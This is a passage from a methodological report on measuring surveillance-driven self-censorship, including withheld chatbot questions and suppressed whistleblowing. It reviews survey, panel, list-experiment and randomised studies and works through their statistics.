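The wording may also have raised the scores. Daoust-Braun and colleagues first told respondents that online surveillance deters some people from these activities, then asked how often this applied to them. They wanted respondents to think specifically about surveillance and to feel free to admit that it affected them. However, a respondent who kept quiet because she was busy or disliked arguments might then attribute her silence to surveillance. The same people had just finished a six-week experiment on whether a stronger sense of being watched leads to self-inhibition, so some of them may already have been thinking about surveillance. An evaluator can estimate the effect of leading wording by asking a random half of the sample a neutral question, such as whether there was anything they decided not to ask a chatbot last month,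 and letting them give the reason in their own words.

People who more often encountered, thought about or discussed dataveillance (the automated, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces) reported more self-inhibition, but the association was weak. After controls for privacy concerns, age, gender and education, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure of salience scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on self-inhibition for searches and 0.09 higher for opinions. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already hold back may pay more attention to news about surveillance.

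Memory is also unreliable. A person can think of a question, drop it within two seconds and forget she ever had it. Or she may read about an arrest and reinterpret an old silence as caution. If Penney is right that chilling is mainly conformity, many people will not know they are holding back and may sincerely answer "never".

### Imagined threats

Questions about an imagined situation do not depend on memory, and an evaluator can use them to test a policy before a company adopts it. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) put several such situations to 1,212 Americans recruited through a crowdsourcing service in March 2014, nine months after the first Snowden disclosures. The table gives the percentage who said each threat would affect them. A dash means the percentage is not in the paper's text.

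| Threat | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving a legal notice about something they posted | 75 | 81 | 59 |
| Government surveillance | 62 | 78 | 78 |
| A friend receiving a legal notice | – | 76 | 77 |
| A vague law against cyberbullying | 39 | 69 | – |
| Surveillance by an internet company | – | 61 | 65 |

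The differences between the rows are more reliable than any single figure, because the same people answered about every threat and a general habit of agreeing with survey statements would raise all the rows. Respondents reacted more strongly to government surveillance than to company surveillance, and almost as strongly to a friend's legal trouble as to government surveillance. The friend's legal trouble is the scenario closest to reading about another chatbot user's arrest. But the friend's notice was about illegal downloading, so some respondents may have meant that they would be more careful about piracy, which is the intended effect of such notices.

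Under government surveillance, 78 per cent of respondents said they would be more careful about what they say, and 62 per cent said they would be less likely to speak about certain topics. Some people therefore expect to be more careful without avoiding those topics.

Survey respondents can predict that they would be careful without having to act on it. In Penney's survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that government surveillance would make them more careful about their searches, while in his Wikipedia data, reading about terrorism fell by perhaps a tenth more than reading in general after the Snowden disclosures. These results are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of page views. If 78 per cent of readers each skipped one in eight of the sensitive articles they would otherwise have read, views of those articles would fall by about 10 per cent.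 An evaluator who took the 78 per cent as the share of missing searches would overestimate the effect almost eightfold.

The reasons people give can mislead too. Penney asked whether respondents would challenge a legal notice they believed was mistaken, and 34 per cent said they would. Among the rest, 81 per cent cited the possible cost. But income had no statistically significant association with willingness to challenge the notice, although richer people should have been more willing if money were the real obstacle. People at every income may fear legal bills, or cost may simply be an easy reason to give.

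Questions about fear measure behaviour even less directly. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert 2025) reports a survey for the Freedom Forum, an American free-speech organisation, in which 65 per cent of 813 respondents said they were afraid to speak freely. The most common reasons were violence and tension with family and friends. When the question specified punishment or retaliation by the government, 27 per cent said they were afraid to post controversial thoughts online. An evaluator who asked only the general question might wrongly attribute people's fear of conflict with their relatives to a chatbot company. The findings that Calvert quotes also treat being afraid to speak as not speaking, although many people are nervous about saying something and say it anyway.

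### Hong Kong before and after the security law

A panel survey asks the same people the same questions more than once. The researcher can compare each person's earlier and later answers, so respondents do not have to remember what they did not do. Mak, Koo and Rojas (2022), in *Social media engagement against fear of restrictions and surveillance*, used a two-wave panel to study political activity on Facebook before and shortly after Hong Kong's national security law took effect in 2020.

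Users who tended to oppose the government were more afraid of the law. Users who were more afraid managed their privacy settings more actively, and those who did so were more politically engaged after the law. Mak and colleagues infer that these users stayed engaged by restricting who could see their activity, a form of displacement from a public audience to a chosen one.

The result does not mean that the law silenced nobody. It concerns one path from fear to engagement, and fear can also reduce engagement directly:

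total effect = direct effect + (effect of fear on privacy management × effect of privacy management on engagement).

Suppose, with invented figures, that each unit of fear raises privacy management by 0.4 units, and each unit of privacy management raises engagement by 0.3. Through this path, a unit of fear raises engagement by 0.12. If fear also makes people give up political posting, with a direct effect of −0.30, the total effect is −0.18, so engagement falls despite the positive path through privacy settings. Also, people who care most about politics may both adjust their settings and post more, without one causing the other.

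Evidence from public posts is less encouraging. In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2023) collected 7 million tweets from Hong Kong users, compared activity before and after the law against a control group of other users, and found that Hong Kong users were censoring themselves. Both studies could be right, because a post that its author now shows only to friends is missing from public data but still counts as engagement in a survey. The studies also used different platforms and measures, so subtracting one result from the other would not show how much speech moved to friends-only posts and how much disappeared.

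A panel with two waves and no unexposed comparison group has the same weakness as any before-and-after count. Some people also drop out between waves, and those who have become afraid have the most reason to. Those who stay may answer less honestly. A 2026 conference paper, *When It Is Dangerous to Support Democracy*, examines whether the security law changed how Hong Kong residents answer survey questions about democracy. If supporters of democracy stop admitting their support to interviewers, a panel will wrongly record a change of opinion.

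### What chatbot users report

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47 per cent had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35 per cent personal finances and 13 per cent legal matters. Tran and colleagues call this a stark disconnect between concern and behaviour.

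This is not necessarily a contradiction, since a patient can regard her medical records as highly sensitive and still go to the doctor. The 47 per cent figure doesn't rule out a chilling effect either, because nobody knows whether it would have been higher if users had trusted the company. "Health" covers a sore knee as well as an HIV test, so a person can truthfully report discussing it and still have held back the question that worried her most. All 300 respondents were users, so the sample left out anyone who had stayed away entirely out of fear.

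The same respondents each judged 30 short descriptions of someone sharing their ChatGPT conversations, with randomly varied details. They found sharing more acceptable when the user had consented, or when the data were anonymous or stripped of identifying details. The type of recipient, such as a hospital, technology company or government agency, made no detectable difference. This seems at odds with Penney's finding that people react more strongly to government surveillance than to company surveillance. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing regardless of who receives the data. Judging whether a use of data is appropriate also differs from predicting what one would stop typing. An evaluator could use such descriptions to choose between safeguards, but would still need to find out whether a safeguard leads people to ask any questions they had stopped asking.

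Interviews give a better idea of which questions people hold back. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who were assigned female at birth and had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Most accepted the privacy risks because the answers were useful, and many disclosed intimate details. Abortion was the main exception, and some were also wary of asking about sexually transmitted infections, sexual orientation or gender identity. Worry about abortion questions was more common in the states with bans, where people feared prosecution.

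That pattern fits fear of legal punishment better than a general dislike of being watched, which should not depend so much on state law. However, four of the 18 participants had asked a chatbot about abortion laws, clinics or care at home, and two of those four lived in states with bans. The participants were chosen for their variety, so the results can't be used to estimate a national percentage, and the study excluded people who had avoided chatbots for these subjects.

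Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked about non-use in *I had nobody to turn to*. They surveyed 73 people in August and September 2026, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about 15 situations involving mental health, sexual health or relationships. One respondent clearly described an action he suppressed and why. Although he otherwise felt positive about chatbots, he would not mention his gender or sexual orientation to one because he feared that the government might be tracking transgender people, and he tried not to "leave a record".

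Most of the other reasons for staying away had nothing to do with being watched. Respondents preferred to talk to friends or doctors, expected wrong or flattering answers, worried that relying on AI would dull their thinking, or disliked the technology altogether. Only 12 per cent of LGBTQ+ respondents had asked or would ask a chatbot for tips on a new sexual experience, compared with an average of 39 per cent for the other relationship questions. One said the idea felt "gross". A fall in use concentrated in sensitive topics is therefore not enough to show that fear caused it, because many people would rather discuss these topics with a person.

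LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to have used a chatbot in a given situation, with a 95 per cent interval from 18.6 points less to 0.5 points more. This gap does not measure suppression, because respondents had many different motives and the comparison group had only 13 people.

Several respondents went to a chatbot because they were afraid of people. One, who had not yet come out, asked a chatbot how transitioning might affect their sexual orientation. Another, in a rural and religious area, said she would be more comfortable with a chatbot than with a person who might be biased. Without the chatbot, they might not have asked these questions. An evaluator who counts only the questions that monitoring suppresses will miss the ones that the chatbot made possible, and a news story about monitoring could suppress those too.

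None of these studies can show how common avoidance is in a whole population. The Swiss survey has a suitable sample, and in 2025 it included questions about AI. According to Latzer and colleagues, 13 per cent of internet users, and 28 per cent of those aged 14 to 19, considered generative AI important for decisions about their physical health. But the survey's questions about deterrence concern the internet as a whole. Asking the same questions about chatbots, and including non-users, would fill much of the gap cheaply.

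### Concern that appears when someone asks

One way to test what people say about their caution is to watch them use a chatbot. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students everyday tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising text, on a simulated version of ChatGPT. The materials contained names, addresses, social security numbers and other personal details. The researchers told the students only afterwards that they were interested in privacy.

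In the first session, the students concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, whenever they tried to send a message containing certain personal details, a panel appeared with options to remove, replace or generalise those details. The students became more aware of privacy and took more steps to protect it, including some that the panel did not offer. Practice may explain part of the change, because the panel always came second. Students may also be less careful with invented details than with their own.

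The experiment still points to a basic difficulty with surveys. A questionnaire about surveillance, like the panel, makes a respondent think about who might read her chats. When she types her questions, she is thinking about her rash or her tax return, so the survey may overstate how often caution affects her in ordinary use. It may be a better guide to the days after a widely reported arrest, when users have been reminded of surveillance. Researchers can test this by randomising who gets a reminder.

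### People who give a safe answer, or none

Frightened people may also understate how much they hold back. In a 2007 telephone survey of Muslim Americans, 70.7 per cent believed that the government was monitoring Muslims' internet activity, yet 89.1 per cent said they had not changed what they did online. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, suggests that respondents may have been unwilling to admit to a stranger on the telephone that they were avoiding surveillance, or so used to suspicion that more of it made no difference.

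Most of them may also have been telling the truth. Many people use the internet mainly for things that no government would care about, and someone who had always been careful would have had no change to report. When asked a less personal question, whether they knew any other Muslims who had changed their behaviour, 77.2 per cent said they did not. Up to 22.8 per cent may therefore have known someone, about twice the maximum share who said they had changed their own behaviour. One cautious person can have many acquaintances, so the higher figure is not an estimate of how many people changed, though the gap might mean that people were hiding their own caution.

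Keller doubts that habituation is the explanation, because of a case in New York. After the Associated Press exposed police surveillance of the city's Muslims in 2011, a report by the CUNY School of Law and a civil liberties coalition found that Muslims had begun to play down their faith and avoid political discussion. This is evidence that surveillance affected people who had long been under suspicion. It doesn't show how many of the 2007 respondents answered falsely, since that survey took place four years earlier and was about something else.

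Other people will not take part at all. Suppose an evaluator invites 1,000 chatbot users to a survey, and 300 of them have held back a question. If a quarter of those 300 reply, along with half of the other 700, the evaluator receives 75 answers from people who have held back and 350 from people who haven't. The survey's estimate is then 75 ÷ 425, or about 18 per cent, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Inviting 10,000 people would produce the same estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

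Recruitment for the reproductive health interviews may have had this problem. Kaleva and colleagues invited 110 people and interviewed 18, all of whom agreed to be recorded. Some of the others had scheduling conflicts, and some never replied. Someone who fears that her questions about abortion could be used in court has good reason to ignore an invitation to a recorded video call about them.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by presenting the survey as being about chatbots in general. Daoust-Braun and colleagues did something similar. They told participants that the research was about online news and information searches, and explained the real purpose at the end. This stops the subject from driving people away, but people who are afraid of handing over data to strangers may still refuse to take part. Surveys of employees who saw wrongdoing carry a similar risk, particularly when the employer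 sends out the survey.

### Hiding an answer in a list

For people who will take part but might not answer honestly, researchers can use a list experiment. They divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a list of ordinary statements, for example:

- I have used a chatbot to write an email.
- I have used a chatbot to plan a meal.
- I have paid for a chatbot.
- I have used a chatbot in a foreign language.

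The other group sees the same four statements plus a fifth: "I have decided not to ask a chatbot something because I was afraid of who might see it." Respondents report only how many statements apply to them, not which ones. A person who answers "3" does not reveal whether the sensitive statement is one of the three.

Because chance alone decided who saw which list, the ordinary statements should apply equally often in both groups. Any difference in the averages comes from the fifth statement:

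share who held back = average with the fifth statement − average without it.

If the averages are 2.4 and 2.1, the difference is 0.3, so an estimated 30 per cent of people have held back a question.

The method pays for this secrecy with precision. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in both, the standard error is

√(1²/500 + 1²/500) = 0.063,

and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 12 percentage points, either side of the estimate. The true share could plausibly be anything from 18 to 42 per cent. If 500 people answered a direct question and 30 per cent said yes, the margin would be

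1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/500) = 0.04,

or 4 points. Even that comparison flatters the list experiment, which needed 1,000 people. Asking all 1,000 directly would bring the margin down to just under 3 points. To achieve a margin of 4 points, the list experiment would need about 9,500 people.

Most of the noise comes from the ordinary statements, because some people have done many of these things and others few. Researchers can reduce it by choosing statements that seldom apply to the same person, so that most totals are close together. If that cut the standard deviation to 0.7, the margin would fall to about 9 points. Fewer people would also find that all four ordinary statements apply to them. Those people can't admit to the fifth privately, because they would have to answer "5".

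The estimate also assumes that the fifth statement doesn't change how people respond to the other four, and that people count honestly. A respondent alarmed by the sensitive statement might report a low number to be safe, which would make the estimate too small.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. They found that people's reluctance to answer truthfully typically distorted direct answers by less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects hardly at all. In their account, people misreport when they have in mind a person or group who might learn their answer, believe that person or group prefers a particular answer, and expect negative consequences for giving a different one.

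The choice is therefore between an answer that may be biased and one that is certainly noisy. The average squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its standard error squared. With 1,000 respondents and a true share of 30 per cent, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the direct question and 6.3 for the list experiment. If the list experiment has no bias of its own, the two methods are equally accurate when the bias of the direct question is

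√(6.3² − 1.4²) ≈ 6 points.

If fear distorts direct answers by less than this threshold, the evaluator should ask directly. With 10,000 respondents, the threshold drops to about 2 points, so the list experiment becomes more attractive.

A list experiment might have been worth trying with the Muslim Americans surveyed in 2007, who had a specific listener to worry about. But with 500 people in each group, it could not reliably have distinguished a true share of 20 per cent who had changed their behaviour from the 11 per cent at most who admitted it. Americans filling in an anonymous online form about chatbots have less reason to lie about a question they decided not to ask, so asking them directly will usually give a better estimate. A list experiment also cannot correct for people who have forgotten the question or who never open the survey.

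## Randomised experiments: reminding people that they are watched

In the Swiss survey by Daoust-Braun and colleagues, people who thought more about surveillance also reported holding back more, but nobody could tell which came first. An experimenter can find out by choosing at random who gets a reminder of surveillance:

effect of the reminder = average among people reminded − average among people not reminded.

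Because people are assigned to groups at random, cautious people and readers of technology news should be about equally common in both. The group without the reminder provides the counterfactual, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate it from a neighbouring country or by extending an earlier trend. The confidence interval accounts for any remaining chance imbalance.

Most of these experiments vary salience, meaning how much people are thinking about being watched when they act. They seldom vary surveillance itself. The same companies and police forces can read both groups' messages, but only one group has just read about it. People who read a news story about an arrest also learn about monitoring that was already going on, so a reminder models the effect of such a story fairly well. It is poor evidence of how people would behave if nobody were monitoring them.

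### Nineteen news articles

The respondents to that survey had just finished a six-week experiment, which Festic and colleagues ran in September and October 2023. It began with 1,026 people chosen to represent German-speaking Swiss internet users, and the analysis covers the 827 who completed at least 12 of its 19 prompts.

Every three days, participants received a prompt containing a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, they were randomly assigned either a version that mentioned dataveillance (70 per cent chance) or a control version that did not (30 per cent). For example, one control article was about new abortion bans in American states, and its counterpart was about women deleting their period-tracking apps for fear that the data could be used in connection with the bans.

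After each article, participants rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online. They also said whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information about it and, if so, pasted a link to what they found. On some subjects they answered a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against Covid, or chose "I don't feel comfortable answering this question online".

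| Outcome | Effect of a dataveillance article | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with sharing an opinion, from 1 to 5 | −0.17 points | −0.21 to −0.13 |
| Comfortable searching, and pasted a link | Odds ratio 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Answered the personal question | Odds ratio 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.93 |

A fall of 0.17 points is what would happen if about one person in six moved down a single step on the scale. The odds ratios need converting. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a person with a 50 per cent chance of searching has odds of 1. Multiplying by 0.87 gives odds of 0.87, and

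0.87 ÷ (1 + 0.87) = 46.5 per cent.

The change in percentage points depends on the starting probability. An odds ratio of 0.77 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 43.5 per cent, but lowers one of 90 per cent only to 87.4 per cent.

Festic and colleagues could detect these small effects because they compared each participant's responses with her own responses at other prompts, which removes lasting differences in how comfortable people are airing their opinions. But comfort ratings don't measure whether people held back from doing something. The personal question comes closer to measuring this, since people either answered it or withheld an answer. The search measure is more doubtful, because a participant in a hurry could say she felt uncomfortable to avoid finding and pasting a link.

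### A very small change in feeling watched

Festic and colleagues expected the articles to work by making people feel watched. They measured this feeling on a five-point scale, using agreement with four statements such as "My every move is watched online". The dataveillance articles raised it by only 0.04 points. If the whole fall in comfort with sharing opinions came through this feeling, each extra point of feeling watched would have to reduce comfort by

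0.17 ÷ 0.04 = 4.25 points,

which is more than the distance from the bottom of the comfort scale to the top. Even with the upper end of the interval, 0.06, the figure would be nearly 3.

The four statements may be a bad measure of the articles' effect. They measure a general conviction, and 82 per cent of the variation in the answers came from lasting differences between people. Someone who already agrees that her every move is watched cannot agree much more after reading one article, even if it has made her think about being watched more.

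The articles may also have reduced comfort without making readers feel more watched. The abortion pair differs in more than surveillance, since the second article describes other women protecting themselves and gives a concrete reason for doing so. A reader could follow their example without feeling any more watched. Real news stories also combine these elements, so the combined effect is still useful to an evaluator who wants to know how such stories affect readers. To isolate the effect of surveillance, the control article could describe women deleting the same apps for another reason, such as inaccurate predictions.

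The researchers also dropped two of the 19 topics, cyber grooming and household electricity use, because people who read the dataveillance version did not report feeling more watched. This could easily have happened by chance. If the articles on every topic truly raised the feeling by 0.08 points, the gap between the raw averages, about two topics in 19 would still show no rise, given that roughly 540 people read one version and 230 the other. Dropping topics for this reason can bias a result towards the hypothesis. The bias is probably slight here, because 17 topics remained and the main analysis compares people with themselves, but an estimate using all 19 would avoid it.

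### Did more reminders have more effect?

Festic and colleagues also tested whether people who happened to receive more dataveillance articles were less comfortable overall. They found a significant association for searching (p = 0.031), but not for opinions or personal questions. The searching result is weak evidence because it is the strongest of three tests. They interpret the mostly null results as a sign that people react in the moment and do not necessarily change in a lasting way.

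This comparison is too weak to support that reading. With a 70 per cent chance at every prompt, about three quarters of people would receive between 11 and 15 of the 19 dataveillance articles, so exposure over the six weeks differed little between most people. The estimated effect on opinions of going from no exposure to constant exposure is −0.42 points, with an interval from about −0.93 to 0.09. That interval includes zero, the −0.17 from the main analysis, and an effect five times as large as −0.17.

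### What the focus groups add

In the spring of 2024, 33 of the participants came to the university for two-hour discussions. The researchers showed them their personal results, and most recognised themselves in the results. Some thought they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university. Festic and colleagues conclude that the experiment is valid and probably underestimates chilling effects.

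This is weak support. A person who is shown a researcher's analysis of her own caution has little evidence to dispute it with, and three members of the research team were in the room for these discussions. The researchers had planned to compare people who experienced chilling effects with people who did not, but when they sorted participants by their individual results, they found nobody who belonged in the second group. That is surprising, since their own model implies that about one person in six became no less comfortable sharing opinions after a dataveillance article. Each person gave at most 19 answers for each outcome, so many more people should have shown no effect by chance.

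Participants in an experiment may work out what the researcher is testing and give the answers they think she wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Nobody in the discussion groups had guessed the experiment's purpose, and most had not noticed that the articles differed. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) also cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson, with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. Demand effects are therefore a smaller worry here than the content of the articles.

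### Refusing to answer in Kazakhstan

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) measured how often people chose "Prefer not to answer" in an online survey. In November 2023, 5,025 people in Kazakhstan completed the survey, which asked whether three things were justified: taking part in protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Just before these questions, about a third of the participants, chosen at random, read that the government can access people's online activity. Another group read that encryption protected their answers, and the rest saw only ordinary instructions.

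The threat was credible. Less than two years earlier, the government had put down mass protests, with hundreds of deaths and thousands of arrests. People there must register their SIM cards with an identity document, and in 2019 the state made internet users install a certificate that allowed it to decrypt their traffic.

| Question | Declined to answer, ordinary instructions | Change after surveillance reminder | Change after privacy assurance |
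|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 28.6% | +4.0 points | +0.8 |
| Sanctions | 31.7% | +2.5 | −0.6 |
| Invasion of Ukraine | 31.6% | +3.2 | +0.7 |

After weighting, the reminder raised refusals by 3.3 percentage points on average. Only the protest question showed a clearly significant effect by itself. A fourth question, on whether working more than 50 hours a week is justified, showed no effect, so the reminder did not simply make people less willing to answer surveys. Everyone received the same three sensitive questions, so the number of chances to give an opinion is known exactly, and the reminder suppressed about 33 answers per 1,000 chances.

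The published interval of about 1.5 to 5.1 points is too narrow. Each person answered three questions, and someone who refuses one is likely to refuse another, but the standard error is about what it would be if all 15,075 answers came from different people. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.5, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.8. That still excludes zero, though the effect could be very small.

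Counting refusals may not capture all of the suppression either. On the question about the invasion, the share answering "not justified" fell by 4.2 percentage points after the reminder, while the share answering "justified" rose by 0.9. The rise could easily be due to chance, but it is consistent with a few people giving a safer answer instead of refusing to answer.

The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa argues that this is because better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous. But higher education is also a sign of being informed, and the reminder raised refusals by 3.9 points among people with higher education and 2.2 points among those without, a difference that is not significant. If each person's answers are again correlated at 0.5, the interval for the difference between the media groups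 almost reaches zero, so the evidence for that difference is only suggestive.

This result is also easy to misread. Karpa's own summary, *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, ends by saying that those who know most say least, but people who followed foreign media were more willing to answer than those who didn't, with or without the reminder. The paper has a more careful reading, in which the reminder may have had little effect on people without foreign media because the nervous ones among them were already refusing to answer.

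### A promise of privacy

The encryption message made no measurable difference. Karpa infers that people are loss-averse about privacy, meaning that losing it affects them more than gaining it, and that privacy technology is therefore no solution to growing surveillance. These conclusions are too strong to rest on one paragraph in a survey. The inference depends on the two messages being equally forceful, but Karpa concedes that the encryption message was bland and close to the ordinary instructions. The message was also hard to believe in a country whose government had tried to decrypt its citizens' traffic.

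An assurance of privacy can even remind people that they might be watched, because someone who reads that her answers are encrypted may start to wonder who would want them. *Sharing is Daring*, an experiment on consent and privacy notices, suggests that prominent notices can push people towards conformity, which privacy law is supposed to limit. A chatbot company that wants to reassure its users should therefore test whether its wording helps.

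### Silence, tone and the majority view

A reminder of surveillance can change whose opinions people hear even if the amount of speech stays the same. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), the American communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff examined whether people would voice their views about a fictional Facebook post. She showed 255 participants a post about American air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. People who supported surveillance were more willing to speak when they believed most others agreed with them, and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. People who merely tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

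Suppose that without a reminder of surveillance, 60 people in the majority and 40 in the minority would post one comment each, and that with a reminder the majority posts 64 comments and the minority 36. An evaluator who counted only the total would see no change, even though dissenting comments fell by a tenth. Stoycheff's sample was small for such a complicated pattern, and the study did not randomly assign who supported surveillance or who felt outnumbered, so those groups may differ in many other ways.

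In a later experiment with 540 Americans, which Festic and colleagues summarise, she compared a website's cookie notice, which signals surveillance, with its content moderation, which signals censorship. Both provoked bad feelings, but only the cookie notice led to chilling effects.

That result helps to explain the findings of "The Myth of the Chilling Effect", in which Suneal Bedi, a business law scholar at Indiana University, tested whether restrictions on what people may post deter them from saying other things. According to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Not the (Speech) Chilling Effect We Think*, the substance of what participants wrote did not change, but the tone became slightly more positive. Bedi and Stoycheff thus agree that moderation does little to silence people. Neither finding implies that surveillance is harmless, and Penney's theory of conformity predicts the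 more positive tone. Little was lost if people had to phrase a complaint politely but still made it, unless the politeness hid how serious the complaint was.

*Can Social Pressure Stifle Free Speech?* (Morales and Samahita, 2023) presents a model in which social pressure can lead people either to state a different view in public or to say nothing. An evaluator who looked only for missing comments would overlook the people who changed what they said.

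### A null result among Austrian students

In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) ran an experiment that used browser histories and taught people about data collection. Some lessons covered facts about privacy, and others practical skills. Festic and colleagues report that the participants were 500 students, most of them women, that neither kind of lesson significantly affected their behaviour, and that those who learned facts experienced fewer chilling effects over time.

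If explaining surveillance made people more fearful, privacy education would do some of the harm it is meant to prevent, so this is welcome news. But it does not contradict the Swiss experiment, for two reasons. A lesson can leave people feeling more in control, whereas an article about women deleting their apps offers mostly a worry. And the study may have been too small. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a study of a given size would reliably find. For two groups of n people each, and an 80 per cent chance of finding it, the minimum is about

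2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

If the students were split evenly between the two lessons and a control group, each group had about 167 students, and the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was 0.31 standard deviations. In Switzerland, comfort with sharing opinions fell by only about 0.13 standard deviations. A one-off comparison of this size would usually miss such an effect, and detecting it reliably would take over 900 people in each group.

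### Being watched while using AI

The experiments described so far concern the internet in general. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) is closer to AI use at work. Participants completed 50 rounds of a task involving images, with recommendations from an AI. Some were told that a member of the research team would review how they had used the AI, and that a call would follow. They used the recommendations less and performed worse than the other participants.

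Pay depended only on performance and was the same in both groups, so people gave up correct answers, and therefore money, to avoid looking dependent on a machine. Because they risked no punishment, the standard legal account, in which people weigh a threatened harm, does not easily explain this, but Penney's conformity account does. If an employer lets staff use a chatbot but tells them that managers will look through the logs, they too could do worse work to avoid seeming lazy.

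This experiment varied the review itself, or at least a specific announcement of it, instead of a general reminder. But participants held back from taking an AI's advice, not from asking it questions. People who are happy to ask a chatbot about a rash may still dislike being seen to need help at work, and the opposite is just as possible.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* describes a design in which everyone writes with the help of AI and only some writers are warned about AI detection. Both groups know that they are in a study, so the comparison measures only the warning's effect on people who already know they are observed. An experiment on withheld questions could give volunteers a chatbot and sensitive and neutral subjects to explore, show half of them a truthful notice that a person may read the chats, and count the questions on each subject. The neutral subjects would serve the same purpose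 as Karpa's question about working hours. This experiment would have the same limit, because volunteers who have signed a consent form know that researchers will see what they type. A provider would learn more by randomising the notice among its ordinary users.

### When everyone is already careful

Suppose 100 people would ask a chatbot a question about their mental health if they were sure nobody else would read it. Because of what they have heard about monitoring, only 80 ask. An experimenter then reminds them about monitoring, and 78 ask.

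effect of the reminder = 80 − 78 = 2 questions

suppressed by monitoring altogether = 100 − 78 = 22 questions.

The experiment is sound, but it does not count the 20 questions that people had stopped asking before it began. Festic and colleagues raise this problem with their own results, because their participants already lived with constant dataveillance. If everyone who can be frightened is already silent, the reminder has no effect, just as it would if nobody cared about monitoring.

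To tell these apart, the experimenter has to remove the fear, which was the purpose of Karpa's privacy assurance. Participants would have to believe that no one could read their questions, for example because the model ran on their own computer with the network disconnected. If they then asked many more sensitive questions than usual but no more neutral ones, fear of being read probably caused the earlier silence.

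### How long a reminder lasts

A reminder can also make the harm look larger than it is. Participants in Switzerland and Kazakhstan answered within minutes of reading about surveillance, when the thought was as fresh as it would ever be. Suppose an article reduces sensitive questions by 10 per cent on the first day and the effect halves every day after that. Over a fortnight, the loss is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … ≈ 20 per cent of one day's questions,

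or about 1.4 per cent of all the questions in that time. An evaluator who applied the first day's figure to the whole fortnight would overstate the harm sevenfold. Some of the missing questions may also turn up later, from people who only put them off.

The effects of reminders can accumulate if each arrives before the last has worn off. With a new article every three days and an effect that halves daily, only an eighth of the effect is left when the next article appears, and the peak settles at about 11 per cent. If the effect takes a week to halve, about three quarters is left, and the peak climbs to nearly 40 per cent, assuming the effects add up. How quickly the effect fades therefore matters more to the total than the size of the first reaction.

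The evidence on whether the effect fades is thin. *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues, 2024) examines trends over the six weeks of the Swiss experiment. Participants' feeling of being watched rose from 3.53 to 3.80. They became less comfortable disclosing personal information, which the researchers interpret as accumulation, but more comfortable sharing opinions, which they interpret partly as recovery. Almost any pattern could be explained as either accumulation or recovery. Everyone received a steady supply of dataveillance articles, so no group shows how comfort would have changed without them. Participants may also have got used to the questions.

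In the AI recommendation experiment, the effect held steady through all 50 rounds. But those participants were expecting a call about their choices, while someone who reads about a stranger's arrest expects no such call. To measure fading directly, an experimenter could send one group a single article, send another group none, and ask both the same questions a day, a week and a month later.

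## Measuring whistleblowing that does not happen

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing inside an organisation to somebody who can act on it. Its absence is the hardest kind of suppressed action to measure. Few employees ever blow the whistle, and because wrongdoers try to hide what they do, an evaluator rarely knows how often there was something to report. A rise in reports can mean that managers are behaving worse or that staff have become braver.

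It helps to split the count into three factors:

reports = wrongdoing × chance that an employee notices × chance that she reports it.

The table applies this to an invented company, assuming at most one report per incident.

| | Incidents | Noticed | Reported, if noticed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 200 | 50% | 40% | 40 |
| More wrongdoing, more fear | 320 | 50% | 25% | 40 |
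| Less noticed, less fear | 200 | 25% | 80% | 40 |

In the year with more fear, employees noticed 160 incidents. At the old rate they would have reported 64 of them, so 24 reports are missing even though the number of reports did not change. In the last row, staff might have started working from home, where they notice half as many incidents, while a better hotline doubled their willingness to report.

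A fall in whistleblowing reports is harder to detect when there are few reports to begin with. If reports fell from 40 to 30, the drop of 10 would be only slightly larger than its standard error, √(40 + 30) ≈ 8.4. To detect a fall of a quarter reliably, an evaluator would need about 220 reports in the earlier period.

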